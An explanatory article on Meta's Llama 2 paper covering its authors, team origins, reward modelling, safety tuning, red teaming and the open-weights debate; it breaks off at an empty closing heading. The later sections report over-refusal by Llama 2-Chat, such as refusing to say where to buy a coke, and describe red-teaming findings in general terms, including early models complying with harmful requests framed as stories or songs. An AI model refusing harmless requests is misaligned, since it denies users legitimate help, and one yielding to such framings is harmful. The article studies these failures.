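# The authors of Meta's Llama 2 paper: who led it, who worked on safety, and where they went

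## The Llama 2 paper and how it credits its 68 authors

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, programs that generate text, which Meta released on 18 July 2023. The accompanying paper has 68 authors, all from GenAI, the company's generative AI group. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained base models and versions tuned for dialogue, called Llama 2-Chat. Meta released both in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a 34-billion-parameter size but held it back because they lacked time to test it properly.

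Parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Meta offered the Llama 2 weights for download and allowed commercial use. Its first Llama models, released in February 2023, were for research only.

A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which for Llama 2 was two trillion tokens. Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leads, explained in the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (2023) that a model gains its knowledge and abilities at this stage, but that users cannot easily access them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, makes the model follow instructions. Meta's team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using prompts with answers written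 by people, and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score new answers, and the developers train the chat model to produce answers that score well. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output so that the developers can fix the faults.

Nathan Lambert, then an RLHF researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, estimated in Interconnects' *Llama 2* that one to three people can produce a good instruction-following model, but that RLHF of the kind used for Llama 2 needs at least six to ten, partly because of the contracts and constant contact with outside data firms. Pretraining and safety work explain part of why the paper has 68 authors rather than ten. Pretraining alone took 3.3 million hours of processor time on two sets of computing clusters,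 and safety evaluation fills almost half of the paper by Lambert's estimate. Long author lists are also common in the field. Language Log's *AI Hyperauthorship* describes the bibliography of another AI paper, in which many entries have large numbers of authors and one has at least 65.

### The byline and the four groups

Hugo Touvron is listed first and Scialom last. Both are corresponding authors and have an asterisk for equal contribution. Louis Martin and Kevin Stone follow Touvron, each with a dagger for "second author". The next 58 names run alphabetically from Peter Albert to Yuchen Zhang. The last seven are, in order, Angela Fan, Melanie Kambadur, Sharan Narang, Aurelien Rodriguez, Robert Stojnic, Sergey Edunov and Scialom.

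Jon Krohn, who hosts the Super Data Science Podcast, interpreted Scialom's place at the end of the author list in the usual academic sense, as the position of a laboratory head who brings in the money and oversees the project. That description fits Scialom only loosely. The asterisk gives him the same standing as Touvron, and the contribution statement in the paper's appendix lists him among the scientific and engineering leads, with the managers in a separate group. Krohn said he had first invited Anthony Hartshorn, a core contributor whose name he recognised, and Hartshorn suggested Scialom instead, which is slight evidence of how the team saw Scialom's role.

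Three of the seven people who led the science and engineering, Guillem Cucurull, Naman Goyal and Ruan Silva, are in the alphabetical part of the byline, which doesn't identify them as leads. The contribution statement sorts all 68 authors into the groups below, listed by first name.

| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering leadership | 7 | Guillem Cucurull, Hugo Touvron, Kevin Stone, Louis Martin, Naman Goyal, Ruan Silva, Thomas Scialom |
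| Technical and management leadership | 6 | Angela Fan, Aurelien Rodriguez, Melanie Kambadur, Robert Stojnic, Sergey Edunov, Sharan Narang |
| Core contributors | 28 | Andrew Poulton, Anthony Hartshorn, Binh Tang, David Esiobu, Diana Liskovich, Eric Michael Smith, Igor Molybog, Iliyan Zarov, Jacob Xu, Jeremy Fu, Jeremy Reizenstein, Marcin Kardas, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Moya Chen, Nikolay Bashlykov, Peter Albert, Prajjwal Bhargava, Punit Singh Koura, Ranjan Subramanian, Ross Taylor, Rui Hou, Thibaut Lavril, Todor Mihaylov, Vedanuj Goswami, Xavier Martinet, Xiaoqing Ellen Tan, Yuchen Zhang, Yuning Mao |
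| Contributors | 27 | Adina Williams, Alan Schelten, Amjad Almahairi, Artem Korenev, Brian Fuller, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Cynthia Gao, Dan Bikel, Hakan Inan, Isabel Kloumann, Jenya Lee, Jian Xiang Kuan, Jude Fernandes, Kalyan Saladi, Lukas Blecher, Madian Khabsa, Pushkar Mishra, Rashi Rungta, Saghar Hosseini, Shruti Bhosale, Soumya Batra, Viktor Kerkez, Wenyin Fu, Yasmine Babaei, Yinghai Lu, Yixin Nie, Zheng Yan |

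Jacob Xu is presumably the Puxin Xu of the byline, since each list has only one Xu.

The groups show rank and very little else. They don't show who built the reward models or ran the pretraining. In the acknowledgments, the authors are more specific about tasks, thanking people by name for organising the red team, giving legal and policy advice, working on partnerships and estimating carbon emissions. Some of the red-team organisers are also authors, but none of the 15 people thanked for organising the annotation is. The annotators themselves are not named, although the authors call their work key to the tuned models. The authors also thank two executives of the GenAI group who are not on the byline, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri, for leadership and support.

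### Where the team came from

Llama 2 drew on three earlier language-model projects at Meta. A mostly American team released OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2022. Another group built Galactica, a model for scientific text, which came out in November 2022. A team based largely in Paris made the first Llama. In *Notes on "Mistral 7B’s secrets" talk by Lample*, the blogger rootavish (2023) reports that Guillaume Lample, a senior member of the Paris team, traced the project to work on mathematical problems. Lample described it as a constraint that OpenAI's Codex, the suitable model at the time, was available only through the company's interface.

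The OPT and Llama teams fought over computing power inside FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, according to a report by the news outlet The Information that McKay summarised in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. The Paris team felt unfairly treated. Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before the release of Llama 1, and people then left both teams. Meta eventually dropped OPT and moved members of both teams to Llama 2. The details of the feud come from unnamed people with direct knowledge, according to the extract of The Information's report that Slashdot carried. The merging of the teams is easier to check, because Goyal is an author of the OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 papers, and Moya Chen, a core contributor to Llama 2, also worked on OPT.

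In February 2023 Meta also set up a new group to build generative AI into its apps, and several people from FAIR joined it. Lambert noticed the result on the day Llama 2 was released, when the organisation behind the model seemed to him distinct from the original FAIR of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

The Llama 2 paper shares six authors with the Llama 1 paper, which had 14: Touvron, Goyal, Rodriguez, Lavril, Martinet and Lachaux. It shares eight with the Galactica paper, which had nine: Scialom, Cucurull, Stojnic, Taylor, Kardas, Hartshorn, Poulton and Kerkez. Ross Taylor had been Galactica's research lead and, before that, a co-founder of Papers with Code, according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. No one is on both earlier papers, so together they supplied 14 of Llama 2's 68 authors. Most of the Llama 2 team was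 therefore on neither, but the 14 who were are concentrated near the top. They hold four of the seven science and engineering posts and two of the six management posts, and seven of the others are core contributors.

Scialom gave the fullest first-hand account of how the project began in a July 2024 interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. He came to research late. He was working in quantitative finance when DeepMind's AlphaGo made him want to understand the technology behind it, and he took a six-month executive course before starting a doctorate with the French company reciTAL and Sorbonne University. He studied text generation with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early work on human feedback inspired some of his papers, but academics had no budget to pay annotators continuously, so he used a second model in place of the human judge. He also contributed to BLOOM, an open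 multilingual model, but says he was not one of its main contributors.

Scialom's first large project at Meta was Galactica. Some users thought it was superb, others attacked it for inventing scientific content, and Meta withdrew it within days. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica's release. Scialom recalled that Meta's leaders then wanted their own ChatGPT as soon as possible, and that a month or two of uncertainty followed. He was then working on Galactica Instruct, a version that could follow instructions inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. It could swap two columns of a table, or find a reference and insert it. The reaction to Galactica kept Meta from releasing it. Scialom said the project was Meta's first to collect annotations for RLHF, which makes it the most direct link between Galactica and Llama 2-Chat.

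Meanwhile, Scialom's colleagues in the Paris office had made Llama 1, and the new project started from that model. OpenAI and Anthropic had published the general idea of RLHF but not the details of using it at scale, and Scialom's team did not know whether they needed 100,000 human annotations, a million or ten million, or how often to retrain the models. He said they "had to reinvent the wheel" in very little time. In the earlier interview with the Super Data Science Podcast, he blamed the same rush for the models' weakness at writing code.

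Touvron came from a different field, image recognition. He took his doctorate in a programme shared between Meta and a university, and became known especially for a 2020 paper on training image transformers with less data. He was then first author of the Llama 1 paper. Martin was one of three equal lead authors of CamemBERT, a 2019 language model for French. Fan was first author of Meta's 2020 paper on a machine translation model that works directly between any two of 100 languages, and Edunov and Goyal were co-authors. Several of the leads had therefore already published together, or in neighbouring groups, before the 2023 reorganisation put them on one project.

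### The Mistral founders

Lample and Timothée Lacroix co-wrote the Llama 1 paper, with Lample as last author. Business Insider later called them two of Llama's key architects. They left Meta and founded Mistral, a Paris company that builds competing open models, with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. Neither Lample nor Lacroix is an author of the Llama 2 paper, but Touvron and colleagues thank both, along with Armand Joulin and Edouard Grave, as members of the original Llama team "who helped get this work started".

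Some people thought that this was too little. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a discussion recorded in the week of the release, the host known as swyx said that not everyone who had worked on Llama 2 was on the paper. He said that Lample had "apparently" worked on it, and that Meta had left out Lample's team because they quit before publication. This is hearsay, and no one else on the recording could confirm it. His co-host, Alessio Fanelli, preferred not to discuss it, since none of them had worked at Meta. Lambert agreed that they had no first-hand knowledge, and mentioned three reorganisations and researchers moving between groups.

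The paper supports part of the complaint, because its authors acknowledge that Lample and Lacroix contributed to the beginning of the work. That doesn't establish whether they contributed enough to be listed as authors, and the cases of two other Llama 1 authors make it doubtful that people were left off simply because they had left Meta. Marie-Anne Lachaux became a founding member of Mistral, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, yet she is listed as a core contributor to Llama 2. Faisal Azhar was still at Meta in 2025, by Business Insider's count, but he is neither listed as an author nor thanked. The same is true of Gautier Izacard, Baptiste Rozière and Eric Hambro, who were also on the Llama 1 team. This pattern is consistent with giving credit for work on Llama 2 specifically, though when each person left could also have mattered.

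Scialom's 2024 interview does not establish how much Guillaume Lample did. In the transcript, Scialom recalls working "mainly with Guillaume" on turning Llama 1 into a chat model. But the transcript is rough (OpenAI appears as "open-air"), and the name may well be a mishearing of Guillem Cucurull's first name. Cucurull was Scialom's colleague from Galactica and a fellow lead on Llama 2.

Outsiders cannot tell how many months Lample and Lacroix worked on Llama 2, whether anyone offered them authorship, or who at Meta decided whom to list. The contribution statement gives no criterion for authorship that could be used to judge their case.

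## Reward modelling, safety tuning and red teaming, and who did them

The Llama 2 paper gives far more detail on how the chat models were tuned than on who tuned them. The procedure dates from 2023, and Meta has since changed parts of it.

### From written answers to comparisons

The team started supervised fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers, but set aside millions of those examples because many were repetitive or poor. Annotators working through outside firms wrote new prompts and answers instead. This much smaller set gave better results, and the team stopped at 27,540 examples. When the team checked 180 of them by hand, the tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so it moved most of the annotation effort to comparisons.

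Another, more general reason was that a model that learns from written answers copies the bad ones along with the good, and its best work is limited by what the best annotators can write. But people can judge which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either. Many on the team had at first preferred supervised data because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability.

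For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and for safety they wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer. Meta received the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last and totaled 1,418,091. Weekly batches mattered because a reward model quickly becomes unreliable on kinds of answers it has not seen, and each new chat model wrote differently from the last. Lambert's estimates of the cost, which he revised a day after the release, ranged from $8 million to $25 million at market rates.

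### Two reward models

The team made each reward model from a copy of the chat model, replacing the last layer so that it produces a single score instead of the next token. They trained one for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, a clear explanation of how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In another, a refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

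Both models learned from the comparisons by minimising a ranking loss, a number that is large when the model scores the rejected answer too close to the chosen one, or above it:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

Here r_c is the score of the chosen answer, r_r is the score of the rejected one, and m is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher. With no margin, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69, and the gap would have to grow to 2 points to bring it back to 0.31. The margin therefore makes the model separate two answers further when the annotator saw a large difference between them.

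The team tried two scales of margin. The smaller ran from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and the larger from 3 down to 0. The helpfulness model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small scale and 62.9% with the large one. Training the safety model with an extra loss term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones made more difference, raising the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4% at a cut-off score of 0.5.

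Accuracy here means how often the model prefers the same answer as the annotator, so guessing would give 50%. The safety model reached 64.5% on Meta's safety test set, against 58.1% for GPT-4 when the team asked it to choose. The safety model agreed with annotators 94.3% of the time when they had found one answer significantly better, and 55.3% of the time when they saw almost no difference. People also disagree with each other more on close pairs, and such pairs became more common as the chat model improved.

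The results only partly support having two models. The helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, scored 62.8% on the safety test, less than two points behind the safety model. The gap was wider on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model scored 56.2%.

### Rejection sampling and PPO

The team used the reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model. Up to the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling, in which the current model generates several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the team fine-tunes the chat model on the best one. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers, and the team trained the smaller models on its output. The third version lost some skills, such as writing rhyming poems, because the team had trained it only on answers from the previous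 version. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

The team added proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last stage. In PPO, the model writes one answer per prompt, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers, whereas in rejection sampling the model writes a whole set of answers before any training. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps training stable and discourages reward hacking, in which a model produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

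PPO needs a single reward, so the team combined the two scores with a simple rule:

- The safety score counts if the team has tagged the prompt as risky, or if that score is below 0.15.
- The helpfulness score counts in all other cases.

If the prompt for the Ponzi scheme explanation has a risk tag, the reward is the safety score of 0.21, and the model learns to avoid such answers. Without the tag, the reward is the helpfulness score of 0.98, because 0.21 is above the cut-off, and the model learns to give more of them. When Touvron and colleagues asked an early variant for jokes for a comedy roast, its answer scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. That safety score is below the cut-off, so the rule would use it as the reward with or without a tag.

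On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags were therefore important, because a helpful but unsafe reply to an untagged risky prompt could still earn a high reward.

By 2024 Meta had changed both the tuning data and the algorithm. Scialom told Latent Space that the tuning of Llama 3 used almost no human-written answers and relied on synthetic data from Llama 2. The team also used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without PPO. People still compared answers, using those of the largest model so that the smaller ones could learn from its better data.

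### Safety tuning

The chat models needed a lot of safety tuning because Meta had not filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data. The researchers wanted the base models to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would remove text about some social groups. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about such groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the tuned chat model.

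Annotators wrote prompts that combined a risk category with a style of attack. The three broad categories were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. The attacks included false premises, role play, misspellings and languages other than English. At first the annotators also wrote the safe replies. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and the team switched entirely to RLHF.

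The team trained six variants of the model to test whether safety training made it less helpful. Each used about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between none and all of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores rose sharply with more safety data, while average helpfulness scores stayed level. However, both sets of scores came from Meta's own reward models, and individual answers changed. When asked for roast jokes, the variant with no safety data wrote them. The variant with a quarter of the safety data objected but offered some milder jokes, and the one with half offered only general advice about humour.

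The last technique was safety context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. For some prompts they used a template written for the risk category. Answers that were already good often became vague and preachy, so the team kept a distilled answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

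### Red teaming and the 34-billion-parameter model

More than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and staff of outside firms, took part in the red teaming. Some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Each participant joined a subteam that focused on one kind of risk or attack. Participants wrote conversations with the model and rated how serious any resulting harm was on a five-point scale. The team also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call those findings marginal and say they dealt with them, but give no figures.

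The testers found that early models often complied with a harmful request if it was framed as a song or story, or in positive and empowering language. Slightly later models called a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway. The team used the conversations as training data and repeated the exercise over several months.

The main measure in red teaming was the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time a tester needed to find a fault rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. On average, each new candidate model also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the testers' skill and effort, and all the tests targeted output in English.

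The Llama 2 paper gives only one reason for holding back the 34-billion-parameter model, which is a lack of time for red teaming. In a Latent Space discussion the week of the release, Fanelli pointed out that the model looked about twice as unsafe as the other sizes in the paper's safety chart, which would also have been a reason for more testing.

### Human ratings and false refusals

For the final safety evaluation, raters judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations). Three people rated each answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Its weakest category was unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer.

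Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards behind these ratings probably favour their own models, which they had trained to similar standards. The raters agreed closely with one another on Llama 2-Chat's answers (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they all applied Meta's rules, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias. The violation rate is also a poor measure of usefulness. Falcon had a rate similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but a lower average rating, 3.88 against 4.45, because its answers were short and often unhelpful.

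A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. The Llama 2 team trained a classifier to detect these false refusals and found them in about 0.05% of answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts. They then tried 210 borderline prompts that contain alarming words but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate was much higher on these prompts, and it rose on both sets as the team added safety data. They concede that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

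Users noticed this almost immediately. On Latent Space, Fanelli described a post in which the model refused to explain how to kill a computer process. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for all the animal emoji, the model replied that listing them would be disrespectful.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measured how often models refuse safe requests. They used 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and labelled every answer by hand. With its original system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. One question it turned down was where to buy a can of coke. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. An early Mistral model refused almost none, but it complied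 with more of the test's unsafe prompts than any other model.

Meta's 0.05% and the 38% from XSTest are compatible, because the XSTest prompts are difficult by design and most users rarely write anything like them. The XSTest results are more useful for finding the cause. Removing the system prompt eliminated well over half of the full refusals, so the written instruction caused a large part of the problem and the training caused the rest. Röttger and colleagues think the models react too strongly to particular words. They report that the Llama 2 authors removed the system prompt in response to the first XSTest results and other criticism.

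Meta tested the safety of its later model Muse Spark before release with PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company Scale AI developed, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

### Who did the work

The paper's acknowledgments list 21 red team organisers. Four of them are also authors, all in the "contributors" group. The other 17, who are not in the byline, are Aaron Fields, Aaron Grattafiori, Aram Markosyan, Chris Rohlf, David Renardy, Davide Testuggine, Harshit Maheshwari, Imanol Arrieta Ibarra, Ivan Evtimov, Joanna Bitton, Laurie H, Li Chen, Matt Wilde, Michael Tontchev, Qing Hu, Sean Brooks and Semarley Jarrett.

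The Llama 2 paper does not list which authors worked on reward modelling or safety tuning, so the best evidence comes from interviews and the authors' publications on closely related subjects.

| Work | Llama 2 authors | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Organising the red team | Dan Bikel, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Pushkar Mishra, Rashi Rungta | Stated in the paper's acknowledgments |
| Leading the tuning of the chat models | Thomas Scialom | Stated in his 2024 interview |
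| Safety tuning | Hakan Inan, Rashi Rungta, Yuning Mao, Brian Fuller, Madian Khabsa | Inferred from Llama Guard |
| Analysis of bias and social groups | Eric Michael Smith, Melanie Kambadur, Adina Williams | Inferred from HolisticBias |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yuning Mao, Jacob (Puxin) Xu | Inferred from LIMA |

Llama Guard is a safety filter that Meta released in December 2023, five months after Llama 2. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label users' prompts and a chat model's answers as safe or unsafe in six risk categories. Meta's in-house red team labelled the 13,997 examples. Eight of the paper's 11 authors had a documented part in Llama 2. Five had co-written its paper and four had organised its red team, with Rungta in both groups. This is good evidence that the same people worked on safety at Meta throughout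 2023. It is weaker evidence about who tuned Llama 2-Chat, because a filter that checks a chat model's input and output is a separate product, and some of the five may have moved to safety work only after July.

HolisticBias, a 2022 list of terms for social groups that researchers use to find bias in language models, supports a narrower but stronger inference. Touvron and colleagues used its terms to count how often different groups appear in the pretraining data. Three of the five HolisticBias authors also co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, which thanks a fourth, Eleonora Presani, for organisational support. At least one of the three very likely worked on that analysis.

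LIMA, a 2023 paper by Mao, Xu and others, reported that a small set of carefully chosen examples can be enough for supervised fine-tuning. The Llama 2 team cited it for a finding similar to their own. Mao and Xu could have brought the idea to Llama 2, but they may have worked on a different part of the project.

Reward modelling is the largest gap in attribution, although the Llama 2 paper calls the reward model's accuracy one of the best guides to the final chat model's quality. This part of the paper cites Scialom's earlier research twice, once on why a reward model needs fresh data and once on fine-tuning a model on its own highest-ranked answers. He probably brought both ideas to the project, but that doesn't establish that he trained the models himself. The only person named in connection with RLHF in the acknowledgments is Vijai Mohan, who is not an author. The team thanks him for discussions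 that inspired one of the paper's figures and for help with an internal demonstration.

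## Meta's case for releasing the weights, and the Responsible Use Guide

In a short section near the end of the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues give their reasons for releasing the weights. They make four claims:

- Collaboration with outside researchers, civil society, policymakers and other companies will make the models better and safer.
- Open releases spread expertise in AI beyond a few large companies, which speeds up innovation.
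- Sharing the models saves others the cost of training their own, and the carbon emissions.
- Small businesses can build on technology that they could not have afforded to develop.

The Llama 2 paper says that open release should be a net benefit to society "when done safely". It acknowledges that some people will try to misuse the models, for instance to generate misinformation or find information about bioterrorism, and says that Meta tuned the chat models to avoid such topics.

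It is unclear which of the 68 authors wrote this argument, or whether any of them did. Several of its sentences appear almost word for word in Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a booklet of advice for developers that came out the same month and lists no authors. The argument is therefore better evidence of the company's position than of any one researcher's views.

Meta's executives put more weight on safety. In its announcement of 18 July, Meta (2023) called the open approach safer because developers and researchers could stress test the models and solve problems quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote on Facebook the same day that more people can find and fix faults in open software, as quoted in IndustryWeek. He repeated the point to investors later that month, according to Tech Brew's *Meta is taking a different approach to the AI race* (2023). Nick Clegg, then Meta's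 head of public policy, also made a commercial argument that is not in the paper. He said companies have historically gained a strategic advantage by releasing open-source software, according to Robison's *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023).

### Outside scrutiny and the problem of recall

Zuckerberg's comparison with software only partly fits. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a model gives a bad answer. Outsiders mostly find faults by trying prompts, and fixing those faults usually takes more training.

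The XSTest study of false refusals is the best example of outside scrutiny helping Llama 2, since Meta's team removed the system prompt partly because of it. But Röttger and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI does not release, so this kind of testing requires access to a model but not to its weights. Weights matter more to researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it.

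The strongest objection is that Meta can't take the weights back. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, written about the later Llama 3.1, pointed out that Meta can't control an open model once it goes online, while its rivals can still shut down a system that misbehaves. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken its safety training. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but Meta can only publish a new version and urge developers to use it, as it does in the guide.

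Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them on the message board 4chan, according to Tech Brew. The leak supports the objection, but it also suggests that releasing weights only to selected researchers gives little protection.

Meta's defenders can reply that a model's permanence matters only if the model is dangerous. Platformer conceded that the AI tools of the time gave little reason to fear Llama 3.1, and Llama 2 was an earlier and weaker model, so this is a good answer for Llama 2. But because the answer depends on what the model can do, Meta has to make the case again for each more capable one.

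### Expertise and the undisclosed training data

The paper did much to spread expertise, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published comparable detail about using RLHF at scale. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests for the weights in the first week, which shows interest but not what anyone learned.

Touvron and colleagues were much less open about the pretraining data. They describe it as a new mix of publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products, but do not name the sources. They removed some sites that held a lot of personal information and gave extra weight to the most factual sources, without naming either.

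The Llama 2 paper does publish some statistics on the pretraining data. About 90% of the text is in English. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contain "he" or a related form and 28% contain "she" or a related form. Among documents that mention a nationality, 69% mention "American". These figures help developers anticipate some biases, but outsiders cannot trace a particular fault to its source or repeat the pretraining.

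In Meta's defence, very few organisations could afford to repeat the pretraining, and most developers need the fine-tuning method, which the paper describes at length. But a writer can't tell from the paper whether Meta trained the model on her books.

Another objection is that open weights spread the skill of adapting models more than the ability to make them. Developers who build on Llama depend on Meta for the next version. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price.

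### Costs, emissions and small firms

Touvron and colleagues estimate that pretraining emitted the equivalent of 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and say that Meta offset all of it. The estimate leaves out cooling, networking equipment and the manufacture of the chips. About 154 tonnes, more than a quarter of the total, came from training the 34-billion-parameter model. Meta held that model back, so others could not use it instead of training their own.

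*Responsible Use*, an analysis by the think tank New America, accepted that Meta had a point about the cost and carbon footprint of many organisations each training a large model. But a download saves emissions only if its user would otherwise have trained a similar model, and most small businesses could not have done so. The emissions argument is therefore weakest for these businesses, which gain most from access, and more convincing for well-funded start-ups, universities and governments. It may not apply to some of the largest technology companies, because they needed Meta's permission to use the models.

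Small firms benefit from free weights, but using them safely still costs money. In the guide, Meta suggests that developers consider RLHF, and Lambert put the cost of Meta's own preference data at $8 million or more. A small firm can avoid most of that cost by starting from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned, and adding ready-made filters such as those on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

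### The guide's four stages

Meta divides the work of building a product into four stages.

1. The developer chooses a use and assesses its risks, looking at how the product could affect its users and other people. Interviews with potential users are one way to do this.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model. This means writing a policy on what the product may produce, preparing data that represents its users, training the model, and testing it with benchmarks, human raters and red teaming.
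3. The developer adds safeguards around the model. A prompt filter can block a request or return a fixed reply. On the output side, a blocklist catches banned phrases but can also block harmless medical text. A classifier, which is a model trained to label text, judges meaning better but is harder to build. Meta recommends testing the whole product again after changes to the way it handles prompts.
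4. The developer tells users about the product's risks and limits, gives them a way to report bad answers, and reviews both the reports and a sample of other answers.

Under this plan the developer takes on duties that the provider of a closed model would at least share, such as filtering, monitoring and responding to complaints. One practical reason is that Meta doesn't see the prompts or answers when a model runs on someone else's computers. The developer also knows the audience, local law and languages involved. Languages matter because Meta did its safety testing in English, and the guide recommends that filters cover every language used where the product is available.

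Meta warns in the Responsible Use Guide that safeguards will not work perfectly and "may be subverted", and people who want to cause harm have no reason to follow the guide. It is more useful to a well-meaning developer who might otherwise release a product without testing it.

### Why the base models need the most care

Developers who choose a base model have the most work to do, because it has had none of Llama 2-Chat's safety tuning. Meta also left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because a model trained on such text needs fewer examples during safety tuning, according to Touvron and colleagues.

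They used a classifier to measure how much toxic text the data contained, and it rated about 0.2% of documents as more likely toxic than not. If those documents were of average length, they would contain about four billion of the two trillion tokens. The method may miss some toxic documents, because the team scored each line separately and averaged the scores, so a long page with a few vicious lines could get a low score.

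Leaving the data unfiltered may have made the base models more likely to produce toxic text. On the ToxiGen test, the 13-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 26.1% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the Llama 1 model of the same size. The authors suggest a larger dataset or a different mix of sources as possible causes. Tuning reduced the rate to almost zero in every size of Llama 2-Chat, but this protects only people who use the chat models or do similar tuning themselves.

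"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" says that developers should deploy Llama 2 models "only after significant safety tuning". In the guide, Meta recommends tuning for anyone who uses a base model but does not require it. The licence does not require it either.

### Binding terms and advice

People accept Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* by clicking a button or by using the models. The agreement includes the Acceptable Use Policy, so both are binding on users, while the Responsible Use Guide is only advice.

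| What the developer should do | Where it appears | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses, such as fraud, weapons development and operating critical infrastructure | Acceptable Use Policy | Yes |
| Tell users about known dangers of the system | Acceptable Use Policy and guide | Yes |
| Avoid passing off the model's output as human work | Acceptable Use Policy | Yes |
| Avoid using Llama 2 or its output to improve other language models | Licence | Yes |
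| Tune a base model for safety | Guide and paper | No |
| Carry out red teaming | Guide | No |
| Filter prompts and answers | Guide | No |
| Give users a way to report bad answers | Guide | No |

The contract also puts most of the legal risk on the user. Meta supplies the models "as is", and users must cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the models. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the models. Meta has to find out about the breach first, and it offers an email address for reporting violations.

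### Whether Llama 2 is open source

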